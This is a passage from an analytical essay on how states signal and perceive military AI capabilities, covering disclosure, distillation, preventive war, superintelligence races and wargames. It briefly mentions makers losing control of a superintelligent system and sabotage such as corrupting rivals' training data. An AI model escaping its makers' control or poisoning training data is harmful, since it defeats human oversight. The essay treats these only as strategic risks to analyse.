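Secrecy also makes a capability harder for its own side to use. Holmes warns that a weapon tends to underperform if its operators never practice with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long write that even in classified wargames, many players lack clearance for the most secret programs and have to trust that they exist and work. One American wargamer called such systems "magic pixie dust". This is a serious problem for AI that is supposed to change how a whole headquarters works, because officers can't build their routines around software they have never seen.

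### Disclosure in a crisis and in peacetime

In 1982, an American Air Force general asked the research organization RAND whether the United States could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis, by unveiling secret weapons. The published answer is Lewis (1989), *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*. Deliberate capability revelation means releasing true information about a hidden capability to change how an adversary assesses the military balance. In the ideal case, an adversary about to attack learns of a "show-stopper" it had not known about and calls off the attack.

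Lewis sets four tests for a capability that could do this. The adversary must not have expected it, and it must startle political leaders as well as their engineers. It must still be secret, because the adversary may otherwise have a countermeasure ready, and its effect on the adversary must be predictable. Lewis thinks the atomic bomb came close to meeting all four and that probably nothing else has. Military AI would have difficulty meeting the first two. Rivals have been able to preview the technology in commercial models for years, and a better planning tool mostly helps a military do what it already does.

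Lewis thinks even a spectacular revelation would seldom stop a war. The people who understand it best are technical staff, whose superiors already receive a stream of alarming reports from offices that want money. Leaders usually enter a crisis for political reasons, which a new weapon does not remove. An adversary that backs down can also work on a countermeasure and try again. Long makes the same point in the International Security interview. Unless the revealing state secures a political gain, such as the settlement of a territorial dispute, it may have given up its secret for a delay of a couple of years. Deterrence rarely produces such a gain, because it succeeds when the other side does nothing.

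All of them see more promise in peacetime disclosure. Lewis suggests that planners who have been surprised a few times will worry about what else they have missed, and so become more cautious in general. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) offers five criteria for deciding what to show, which can be applied to AI:

- How much the rival thinks the capability matters. Beijing may care more about drones that can sink transports than about faster staff work.
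- How the rival's bureaucracy would react. A disclosure that sets its services arguing over who should respond, and how, is worth more than one with an obvious answer.
- How quickly the rival could counter it. In a shorter article with the same title, Mahnken (2021) notes that states have guarded code-breaking and electronic warfare techniques especially closely because opponents can counter them fast. Much AI-assisted hacking belongs in this group.
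- How much effort the countermeasure would take. Defending a fleet against thousands of drones is expensive, whereas patching a program is cheap.
- How soon the disclosing state could take the next step. This favors openness about AI, where a system may be outdated in a year whether or not anyone has seen it.

Beyond deterring a rival, Mahnken wants some disclosures to provoke it into wasting money, and one option is to hint at capabilities that may not exist. A government that wants its reputation to keep the peace should be careful with such methods. A rival that spends heavily in response is arming itself, and if it catches a bluff, it will be slower to believe later claims that are true. Lewis likewise warns against becoming known as an "inveterate schemer".

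The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is more hopeful about disclosure in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, use a formal model of bargaining to identify three reasons for a state to reveal a secret capability during a confrontation:

| Reason to reveal | Situation | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
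| To substitute for a show of force | The rival behaves as if the military balance were better for it than it is | The revealing state is much stronger, and the rival notices the disclosure and recalculates |
| To reduce risk | The two sides are about equal, and the rival's leaders are gambling | The revealing state understands those leaders and their domestic politics well enough to aim the signal |
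| To compensate | A poor performance in another war has lowered the state's reputation | Rivals are still revising their estimates |

If China surrounded Taiwan with ships and aircraft, for instance, the United States might reveal a secret technology instead of sending more aircraft carriers. This would give both governments time to look for a way to end the crisis.

The model has two states, an aggressor and a defender, that see their rivalry as zero-sum. Each has private information about its own forces, and they often quarrel over something they regard as indivisible. Both would rather avoid the losses war would bring. Under these assumptions, misjudging the other side's strength is one of the main causes of war, so correcting the misjudgment unsurprisingly helps. Lewis's objections mostly concern what this setup leaves out or simplifies, such as the staffs that garble the message and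 the next round of the competition.

Jensen and colleagues suggest that a Chinese gamble over Taiwan might owe more to "palace intrigue and economic decline" than to military judgment. New information about American weapons would not change the intrigue or the decline, which further weakens the case for reducing risk. Their third reason also weakens the other two, because a rival cannot take an unveiling as a sign of strength if states unveil new technology after doing badly in a war.

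### How far evidence should move a belief

Evidence should change an adversary's mind to the extent that it would be more likely if the capability were real than if it were not. Say an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the defender's AI is as good as advertised. It then watches a staged demonstration. A defender with the real thing would manage an impressive show 90 percent of the time, but one without it could still manage 60 percent of the time, through careful preparation. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's belief becomes

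(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

Suppose the attacker instead sees the system used in combat, where a real capability succeeds 60 percent of the time and a hollow one 10 percent. After a success, its belief is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

These invented figures also show what happens when things go wrong:

| What the attacker sees | Chance if the capability is real | Chance if it is not | Belief afterward, from 50% |
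|---|---|---|---|
| An impressive staged demonstration | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| A planned demonstration that flops | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Success in combat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Failure in combat | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |

The difference between 60 and 86 percent belief can decide whether the attacker goes ahead. In the earlier calculation, it attacked if it put its chance of winning above 40 percent. Suppose that chance is 55 percent against ordinary AI and 35 percent against the advertised kind. If the attacker thinks the two are equally likely, it puts its overall chance at 45 percent and attacks. The demonstration leaves its belief in the advertised AI at 60 percent and its chance of winning at 43 percent, so it still attacks. The success in combat leaves them at 86 percent and about 38 percent, so it holds back. In this example, belief must reach 75 percent to deter the attack.

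Five successful demonstrations would raise the belief to 88 percent if each were independent evidence. They usually aren't independent, because the same trick can work in all five. Combat is persuasive because it is hard to stage, but that also makes it risky. Even a defender with excellent systems has a 40 percent chance of ending up with a worse reputation than before. A defender that suspects its systems are mediocre should stick to demonstrations.

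### Why software is harder to show than missiles

A missile test is a better guide to wartime performance than an exercise with an AI targeting program. Foreign radars and satellites can track a test missile and measure how far it flew, and a missile that flew 4,000 kilometers over an ocean can probably fly 4,000 kilometers toward a target. A targeting program that does well in an exercise may still do badly against an enemy that jams its sensors, disguises vehicles or feeds it false data.

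Software for attacking other software is even harder to display. According to a ClearanceJobs (2013) summary of Martin Libicki's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (RAND, 2013), a cyberattack has to fit a specific target, and proof that hackers can get into a system is not proof that they can make it fail. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) adds that a public demonstration can make a cyber threat less credible, because the target repairs the weakness. In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, Libicki (2018) suggests that the threat of American reprisals in cyberspace still contributes to deterrence, as long as other countries understand that the United States is capable of impressive operations. A state can have this general reputation without giving up any particular weapon, although Libicki sees other weaknesses in cyberattack as a deterrent.

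### Tests, exercises and combat

A rival watching a public drone swarm exercise can count the aircraft, watch how they keep formation and see whether they hit their targets. But, as with the autonomous blockade, it can't see how much the machines decide for themselves, because engineers might have programmed the routes in advance or operators might have been steering them remotely. The military can also release film of only the one run that worked. The exercise also reveals radio signals and tactics that the rival's engineers can study.

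A public demonstration may also fail. Lewis recalls that American planners stopped test-firing missiles from operational silos after four unimpressive launches in the 1960s, largely because they feared what more failures would signal.

Appearances can mislead even specialists. Holmes cites Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with weapons and antennas crowded onto their decks, looked more formidable than superior American ships that stored their missiles inside the hull. A state that uses AI mostly in drones may likewise look stronger than one that uses it mostly in logistics and planning, even if the second would fight better.

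Rivals can check the results of combat. Satellite pictures show what a strike destroyed, and the side that was hit has its own record. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the success was due to AI and how much to spies, pilots or luck, so the victor can exaggerate the AI's share at little risk.

Methods also lose value once they are used in combat, particularly when governments explain them afterward. In *Is Warfare Becoming More Performative?*, Spector (2025), a US Navy officer, describes how Ukraine, Israel and the United States published unusual detail about three operations in June 2025. The disclosures covered Ukraine's use of commercial trucks to launch drones, autonomous systems that Israel had placed inside Iran months earlier, and a decoy flight of American bombers. Spector thinks the disclosures were worth this loss, partly because Ukrainian drone methods go out of date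 within months anyway. That judgment rests on how impressive the operations looked, and Spector concedes that it is hard to know how leaders in Moscow and Beijing saw them. A method that goes out of date within months can also support a reputation only for a limited time.

### Documents, deployments, allies and leaks

Strategy documents are the easiest evidence to produce. Any government can announce that it intends to dominate military AI, and one that is behind has at least as much reason to do so. If strong and weak states are equally likely to publish such a document, it should not change a reader's estimate of which kind of state published it. Budgets are somewhat better evidence because they commit real money and legislators debate them in public. But they show effort rather than results, and a rival can learn from them which problems the military most wants to solve.

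Fielding systems at scale is much harder to fake. A force with 50,000 attack drones needs factories, depots, trained crews and regular exercises. Lewis argues that a country that somehow built a large aircraft carrier in secret would still reveal it during the years of training needed to fly planes from it. Mahnken adds that commercial satellites and phone cameras have made concealment harder, which helps a state that wants to be seen.

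Mass fielding reveals how many drones a state has and where they are based, and a rival may capture or buy a sample. But a rival also needs a long time to counter it, which makes it the kind of capability Green and Long recommend disclosing. For deterrence by denial, it may matter more than anything else on this list, because the drones that convince the rival would also stop the landing. The quality of their software remains hidden.

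Allies can vouch for a system that a rival cannot inspect. If Japan or Britain tests an American battle-management program and then makes its own forces depend on it, that is better evidence of the program's quality than an American press release. A rival will discount this evidence somewhat, since a country under American protection wants that protection to look strong. Sharing the system also means more people could leak its details. Long points out in the International Security interview that governments have to decide which allies may see sensitive capabilities, and that planning becomes awkward when only some allies can.

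Vague hints give an adversary less to work with than other disclosures do, but for the same reason they prove little. Mahnken's examples of how states reveal capabilities include "leaked" press stories and President Trump's references to a "super duper missile". An adversary may trust what its spies have stolen more than what a spokesman has told it, so a genuine leak can do more for a reputation than an official announcement. It can also do great damage, because the government has not chosen what the leak contains.

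### Published models and copying

A released AI model is the only kind of AI that a rival can test for itself, and such tests are better evidence about American models than any military parade. Companies can inflate their benchmark scores by training on similar questions or reporting only the good results, but a foreign laboratory that asks the model thousands of its own questions is harder to fool.

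A lead on benchmarks is weak evidence about American forces. A benchmark might measure whether a model solves math problems or whether users like its answers. A military needs the model to run on classified networks, read military sensor data, keep working under jamming and reach officers who know when to trust it. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) calls access to the best models a necessary condition for a military edge, and adds that the armed forces still have to integrate, test and deploy them.

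A rival with enough access to test a model can also copy much of what the model can do. In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and train a cheaper "student" on its answers. They don't need the teacher's code or internal settings. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers produced a capable instruction-following model this way for $600. That sum excludes the cost of originally training the student, Meta's Llama, which Elbaum puts at $82,000.

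Elbaum thinks distillation is a major reason the gap between the top American and Chinese models has narrowed. On Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, the gap fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026. Neither number translates into a difference in military strength, but the trend matters for a reputation that rests on having the best models.

An American company's new model might be a year ahead of anything that Chinese laboratories could build unaided. If they can copy most of its abilities within four months of its release, the lead from that model lasts about four months. If the company first gives the Pentagon exclusive use for six months, the lead lasts about ten. Elbaum recommends delaying public releases in this way and placing Pentagon liaisons inside the companies to spot important new abilities. The delay would lengthen the real lead but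 hide the best evidence for it. During those six months, Chinese analysts would judge the United States by its previous model, unless someone told them about the new one.

Copying does less to close a gap in how armed forces use AI, because a distilled model comes without the leading state's sensor data, trained staff or experience of what goes wrong in the field. These advantages last longer, but they are harder for a rival to see.

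### Announcing a capability without the method

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. In July, Anthropic had been much more open about attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, none of which affected systems in use.

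The companies did not present the December announcement as deterrence. They said that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They urged a faster move to the newer post-quantum standards, which do not share the weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the announcement as part of an effort to calm fears after a week of confusing warnings. The government and the companies had to alert the public without causing panic or helping adversaries.

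A foreign intelligence service would still have read the claim for what it implied about American AI. The claim alone proves little, but others supported it by acting in ways that would have been expensive and embarrassing if it were a bluff. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their own replacement (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of the discovery through classified channels, confirmed that it was new and valid (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

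The announcement left out the method, but it still alerted mathematicians in other countries that there are weaknesses to find and gave their governments a reason to replace their own encryption sooner. Replacing encryption takes years, so a state that could exploit the weaknesses would not lose that ability immediately. A rival could reasonably conclude that two American laboratories have models capable of such discoveries, but it would have learned much less about whether American forces could use one in a war.

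## When a believed AI lead provokes an attack or a build-up

A rival that comes to believe in an American lead in military AI has a reason to attack soon if it thinks it could win a war today but would have no hope of winning in five years. It may instead conclude that a war would already be hopeless. A rival that doesn't want war may still respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch them at shorter notice.

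### Attacking before the odds get worse

Fear of future weakness can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid, because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. The state that is gaining strength can promise to treat its rival fairly, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Robert Powell's 2006 work as the canonical example. Such a war can break out even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is, so demonstrations of capability do not solve the problem.

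Suppose, with invented numbers, that China and the United States dispute something worth 1 in total. The present accounts for 10 percent of that value and the future for 90 percent. A war would settle the dispute for good, but each side would lose 0.15 in the fighting, whoever won. With an even chance of winning, China can expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from fighting now.

Chinese leaders then come to expect that American AI will cut their odds to 20 percent. After that, a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 to them, so the United States could keep the peace by leaving them 0.05 and no more. The most it can offer today is everything in dispute for the present. Even with that offer, peace is worth at most

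0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

to China, so it fights. The United States would gladly promise a larger share of the future to avoid the war, but China has no reason to believe it. If the odds stay even, the United States has to go on leaving China 0.35, and peace can be worth up to

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415

which is more than China gets from fighting.

| Odds of winning that China expects later | Most that peace can be worth to it | Result, when fighting now is worth 0.35 |
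|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.415 | A settlement exists |
| 45% | 0.37 | A settlement exists |
| 40% | 0.325 | China fights |
| 20% | 0.145 | China fights |

China fights if it expects its odds of winning to fall below about 43 percent. A drop of only seven points is enough because the future counts for much more than the present. China doesn't have to be sure of the decline. If it sees a chance *r* that its odds will fall to 20 percent and otherwise expects them to stay even, peace is worth up to 0.415 − 0.27*r*, and China fights once *r* exceeds about 24 percent. Its analysts could therefore recommend war even if they thought the American lead was probably hype.

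If American AI had already cut China's odds of winning to 20 percent, fighting now would give China a payoff of only 0.05, so it would hold back. In this model, a lead deters a rival that thinks it already exists but provokes one that thinks it is still coming. American officials and companies mostly talk about a future lead, describing a race to win, dominance to achieve, and a gap that should grow to 12 or 24 months.

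The model's assumption that the stronger state would press its advantage to the limit is harsh. According to Patell and Guest, researchers disagree sharply about how likely a preventive war over AI is. If the damage from war exceeded 0.4 for each side, China would get less than 0.1 from fighting at even odds, and would prefer peace even if it expected nothing later. Nuclear weapons raise the damage at least that far. They also limit how badly a stronger state can treat a weaker one that can still retaliate.

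### When a rival fears for its missiles

AI could remove that limit. If Chinese leaders thought that the United States would one day be able to disarm them and dictate terms, the future might have a negative value for them. If that value were −0.5, peace would be worth at most 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35, and they would do better to fight now even if their losses from the war came to 0.8.

Russia and China keep many of their missiles on mobile launchers, which are hard for an enemy to find and hit. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes American interest in tracking the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power. Russia and China feared that the same technology could eventually threaten their own launchers. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind.

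Geist and Lohn's paper came out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, where nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials considered the years up to 2040. It concludes that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A false reputation is enough because a rival decides how many launchers to build from the losses it expects. Suppose it wants ten launchers to survive a first strike. It needs 20 if it expects the enemy to find and destroy half of them, and 100 if it expects to lose 90 percent. American AI that could find only half the launchers, but had a reputation for finding 90 percent, would push the rival to build five times as many as it needed. A rival that could not build them in time might decide to launch on the first warning of an attack,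 or to strike first.

Even after a launcher is found, it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, destroying a single launcher with high confidence takes three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones, fired from submarines ten minutes away. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it, and even conventional weapons might work if their flight time were only a few minutes. The opportunity to attack would last only minutes. A reputation for AI tracking should therefore alarm a rival most when short-range missiles are also gathering near its borders.

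The workshops disagreed about whether AI would ever be good enough to track the launchers. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it would. Another group, which included a leading expert on AI systems that learn to produce convincing fakes, thought the side hiding the launchers could always fool it. A government that trusted its decoys would feel no need to arm or strike. Participants did agree that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

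These opinions come from a few dozen people who met five years before ChatGPT, and Geist and Lohn suspect that unworried engineers were underrepresented. Still, Russia's behavior fits the participants' reasoning. In 2015, Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone that would carry a huge warhead across the ocean and steer itself around American defenses. Geist and Lohn see it as a response to American missile defenses and to American skill at targeting nuclear forces. Russia also returned to large missiles in fixed silos, which it would probably have to launch before an incoming strike arrived. Russia feared much more than AI, so this is evidence of how a frightened nuclear power arms itself rather than of how a reputation for better AI affects adversaries. Western observers then took Status-6 for a doomsday weapon, although Moscow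 probably meant it as a last resort for retaliation.

The same fear can also give the stronger state some advantage. Geist and Lohn point out that a rival that suspects its missiles are vulnerable may back down in a crisis even if no one threatens it. A government that wants this leverage has to accept the risk that the rival will attack or build up its forces instead.

### The trap in racing for superintelligence

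The incentive to attack early is greatest if the coming lead would be overwhelming. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and ask what a rational rival would do.

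A rival would see the American project as a threat to its own existence and consider attacking data centers and chip factories before the project was finished. It might risk such an attack if it thought the war could stay limited. Katzke and Futerman note that advocates give Beijing and Moscow plenty of reason to worry. In a 2024 essay, for instance, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

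Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might escape the danger:

- The rival has not grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides its progress. This would be very hard, since the rival can watch electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- The rival thinks it may win the race itself. This requires a contest so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

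Spying doesn't solve the problem, because stealing the research would erase the American lead, and a rival that couldn't steal it would have more reason to attack. The same assumptions also make success dangerous for the winner. A system that could overpower any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, those few people could use it to overpower their own democracy.

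Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, a game in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each side and a mutual race at 1. In their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and one that is left behind gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do so. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for being left behind. If it were −20 instead of 0, the state would need to be 72 percent sure.

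### Threatening to sabotage a lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would attack a project of this kind, and they propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state considering a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project, so it would not try. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project wants a leading United States to deter China, whereas this proposal is meant to deter whichever state is pulling ahead.

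The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first learn what to target. Insiders or hackers might then quietly corrupt training data or make chips fail, much as the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, followed by missiles aimed at data centers and, in the worst case, a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think defense is impractical, because an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

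They think this is already the default situation, though governments would have to maintain it. They recommend that states clarify their escalation ladders, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections, so that rivals can distinguish a bid for dominance from a chatbot service. Under this system, a state that rivals believe is about to pull far ahead becomes a target.

Katzke and Futerman expect much the same attacks and see them as a reason to avoid a race, because a limited strike on a nuclear power could grow into a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to discourage the race before anyone strikes. Their scheme faces the disclosure problem that Green and Long describe. Each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge, but a side that proves it has access to a rival's data center also shows the rival what to repair. Copies and backups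 might also limit the damage to a few months' delay.

Dominance is also hard to distinguish from ordinary military strength. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and manufacture drones domestically. They also list next-generation drones and AI cyberweapons among the possible "superweapons" that could let one state subdue others without upsetting the nuclear balance. A rival could easily see a government's sensible purchase of such weapons as a reason for sabotage.

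### Whether a lead would be decisive, or visible in time

Patell and Guest cite several analysts who doubt that AI could give any state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below what it considered disastrous, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. A system that found 95 of 100 missiles would still miss five, which could destroy five cities.

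Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to a sudden leap in military AI. If the technology improves gradually, other states can develop or copy it and stay roughly level. They say the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing for superintelligence. Because rivals can keep up, a modest lead in drones or planning software is less likely to provoke a desperate attack, but also less likely to intimidate anyone.

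These doubts reassure a rival only if it shares them. Patell and Guest think that foreign governments could become extremely worried about a decisive American advantage even if it turned out to be impossible, because they would have to decide how to respond before anyone knew.

A government that plans to sabotage a dangerous project also has to recognize it in time. Gradual progress gives plenty of warning but may never look dangerous enough to justify an attack. A sudden leap would justify one but might be over before the government's leaders had met. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a system that will help build its own successor. Hendrycks and colleagues expect hacked phones and office messages to provide that information. Rivals could also mistakenly attack a harmless project because its owner had boasted about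 it.

### The case for keeping a lead anyway

Supporters of an American lead can answer that rivals will arm whatever the United States says. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Hendrycks and colleagues add that armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be toothless. This is a good reason not to blame every Chinese weapon on American boasting. But American behavior may affect which weapons a rival builds and how quickly it is ready to fire them, and a missile on a hair trigger is more dangerous than another research program. The reply also doesn't address the risk of a preventive attack, since a rival arming as fast as it can may still expect to lose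 the race.

They can also say that falling behind would be worse than the risks of competing. In an example from Katzke and Futerman that supports this argument, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it first if the United States does not. A government that considers the two outcomes equally bad will build it. But Chinese leaders can reason the same way. If American leaders think falling behind is bad enough to justify gambling with human survival, Chinese leaders may think it justifies attacking American data centers.

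A third answer is that the United States can combine its lead with reassurance, which Schelling's conditions for deterrence require in any case. This depends on whether the United States can make its promises believable.

### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They identify two obstacles. First, a promise made today has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger and has much less to fear from breaking it. Second, even if the current government is sincere, its successors may not be, or it may change its mind once it has more power.

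Costly signals work less well for showing restraint than for showing resolve. A government that secretly plans to dominate China has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early war, so it will spend just as much to look harmless, and money spent in advance proves little. A promise is more useful if breaking it carries a penalty, but the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. An aggressive government that would gain 60 from dominating China and lose 20 for breaking its promise will break it.

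Their practical suggestions include:

- public pledges and regular talks
- respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how American AI models should behave
- senior appointments for people with a record of caution about force
- less secrecy toward Congress about weapons developed with AI
- a larger role for Congress in any decision to strike first

Patell and Guest consider each of these measures weak alone and hope that several together would be enough. They could still fail because of their details. One earlier war powers bill covered only combat that was carried out by members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which might exclude a quick strike by machines. Engineers also can't yet guarantee that a model will follow its instructions, and a new model could have different instructions.

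More speculative measures would put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy has fired, or systems that shut down important American assets after an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of this today.

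Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain whether the lead will come. In the earlier example, China fights if it sees more than a 24 percent chance of ending up at 20 percent odds with the United States pressing its advantage. If China is certain that the American lead will come, it must be 76 percent confident of American restraint to stay at peace. If it thinks the lead is only 50 percent likely, 52 percent confidence is enough. A boast that convinces a rival that dominance is coming therefore increases the reassurance the rival needs. Patell and Guest admit that reassurance can also backfire, because a rival might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming.

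### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The two governments have started with much smaller steps. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024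 the two countries had made a narrower statement, about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Lonergan classifies the September plans as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They include no verification or enforcement, and they do not change the balance of AI power. An alert channel could be very useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake and Beijing had an hour to decide whether it was under attack. It would do little to reassure a Chinese leader who understood American intentions today but feared what the United States would do with a large lead in 2030. China also cannot verify the pledge on human involvement.

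Other American policies suggest the opposite. When Trump agreed to the alert system, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on relations after the Shenzhen meeting. These restrictions may well protect the lead, but they are also a sign to China that the United States intends to widen it.

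Geist and Lohn suggest an agreement that would deal more directly with the fear of a disarming strike, in which nuclear powers promise, with verification, to keep weapons suited to destroying mobile launchers at least a certain distance from those launchers. Tracking software would be much less threatening if the missiles were too far away to use its results in time. Inspectors can also check the location of a missile battery far more easily than the quality of an algorithm.

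## Experiments and wargames

In theory, a country that believes its rival has better military AI could hold back, build up its forces or attack early. Researchers can test such predictions by giving people an imaginary crisis, varying one fact about the rival's AI, and comparing what each group decides. Because researchers assign the versions at random, a clear difference between large groups probably comes from the fact they changed. However, the participants risk nothing, and most have never advised a government on war.

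### A rival whose AI is known or unknown

In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises, which Jensen, Atalan and Macias describe in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They all advised Green State, a fictional country with a treaty commitment to its small ally, Orange State. Green's rival, Purple State, had a maritime dispute with Orange. Green and Purple both had a second-strike capability, nuclear forces that could survive a first attack and retaliate.

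The researchers randomly split the players into two groups and put them in separate rooms. Both groups read the same account of the crisis and the military balance but received different intelligence on Purple's AI. One group learned how much AI Purple used and that the two sides were about equal. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how capable it was or how it influenced Purple's decisions.

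The crisis then escalated over three rounds:

1. **Pressure on Orange.** Each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which offered diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures at six levels of severity.
2. **A limited attack.** Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base. Half got through, and the attack killed four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's battle network that they wanted to hit.
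3. **A wider war.** Purple struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars, air bases and ports with conventional weapons, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green carried out more strikes. Players chose again.

CSIS found only one statistically significant difference between the groups:

| What CSIS compared | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of measures, round 1 | A mix, with much diplomacy | A mix, with much diplomacy | No |
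| Average severity, round 1 | About the same | About the same | No |
| Preferred target in the battle network | Data processing and decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Estimated nuclear risk, round 2 | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
| Estimated nuclear risk, round 3 | Higher than in round 2 | Higher than in round 2 | No |
| Military response, round 3 | Limited strikes | More aggressive strikes, still non-nuclear | Yes |

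The two groups' first-round choices were similar in average severity but spread differently across the scale. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level ten times and level 3, near the middle of the scale, 14 times (36 percent of their choices). The other group chose the mildest level four times and level 3 23 times (60 percent). Jensen and his colleagues suggest that the first group trusted Purple's systems to detect a faint signal, while the second used firmer moves to find out what Purple could do.

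These differences could easily be due to chance. The percentages imply about 39 choices per group, or 13 players making three each. If every choice were independent, a gap as wide as 36 versus 60 percent would arise by chance roughly three or four times in a hundred. The real odds are probably higher because each player made several choices, players in the same room discussed the crisis, and a gap could have appeared at any of the six levels.

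The significant result from round 3 could also be due to chance. With six independent comparisons, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5 percent level even if knowledge of the rival's AI has no effect (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The null results are also weak evidence of no effect, because with 14 or 15 people per group, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the share choosing a given option differed by about 50 percentage points, say 25 versus 75 percent.

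CSIS writes that the "balance of AI/ML capabilities" did not affect how players managed the crisis, but the experiment varied what players knew, not the balance itself. No player faced a rival they believed had better or worse AI than their own. The researchers had also scripted Purple's moves in advance, so no decision by the players could have deterred it.

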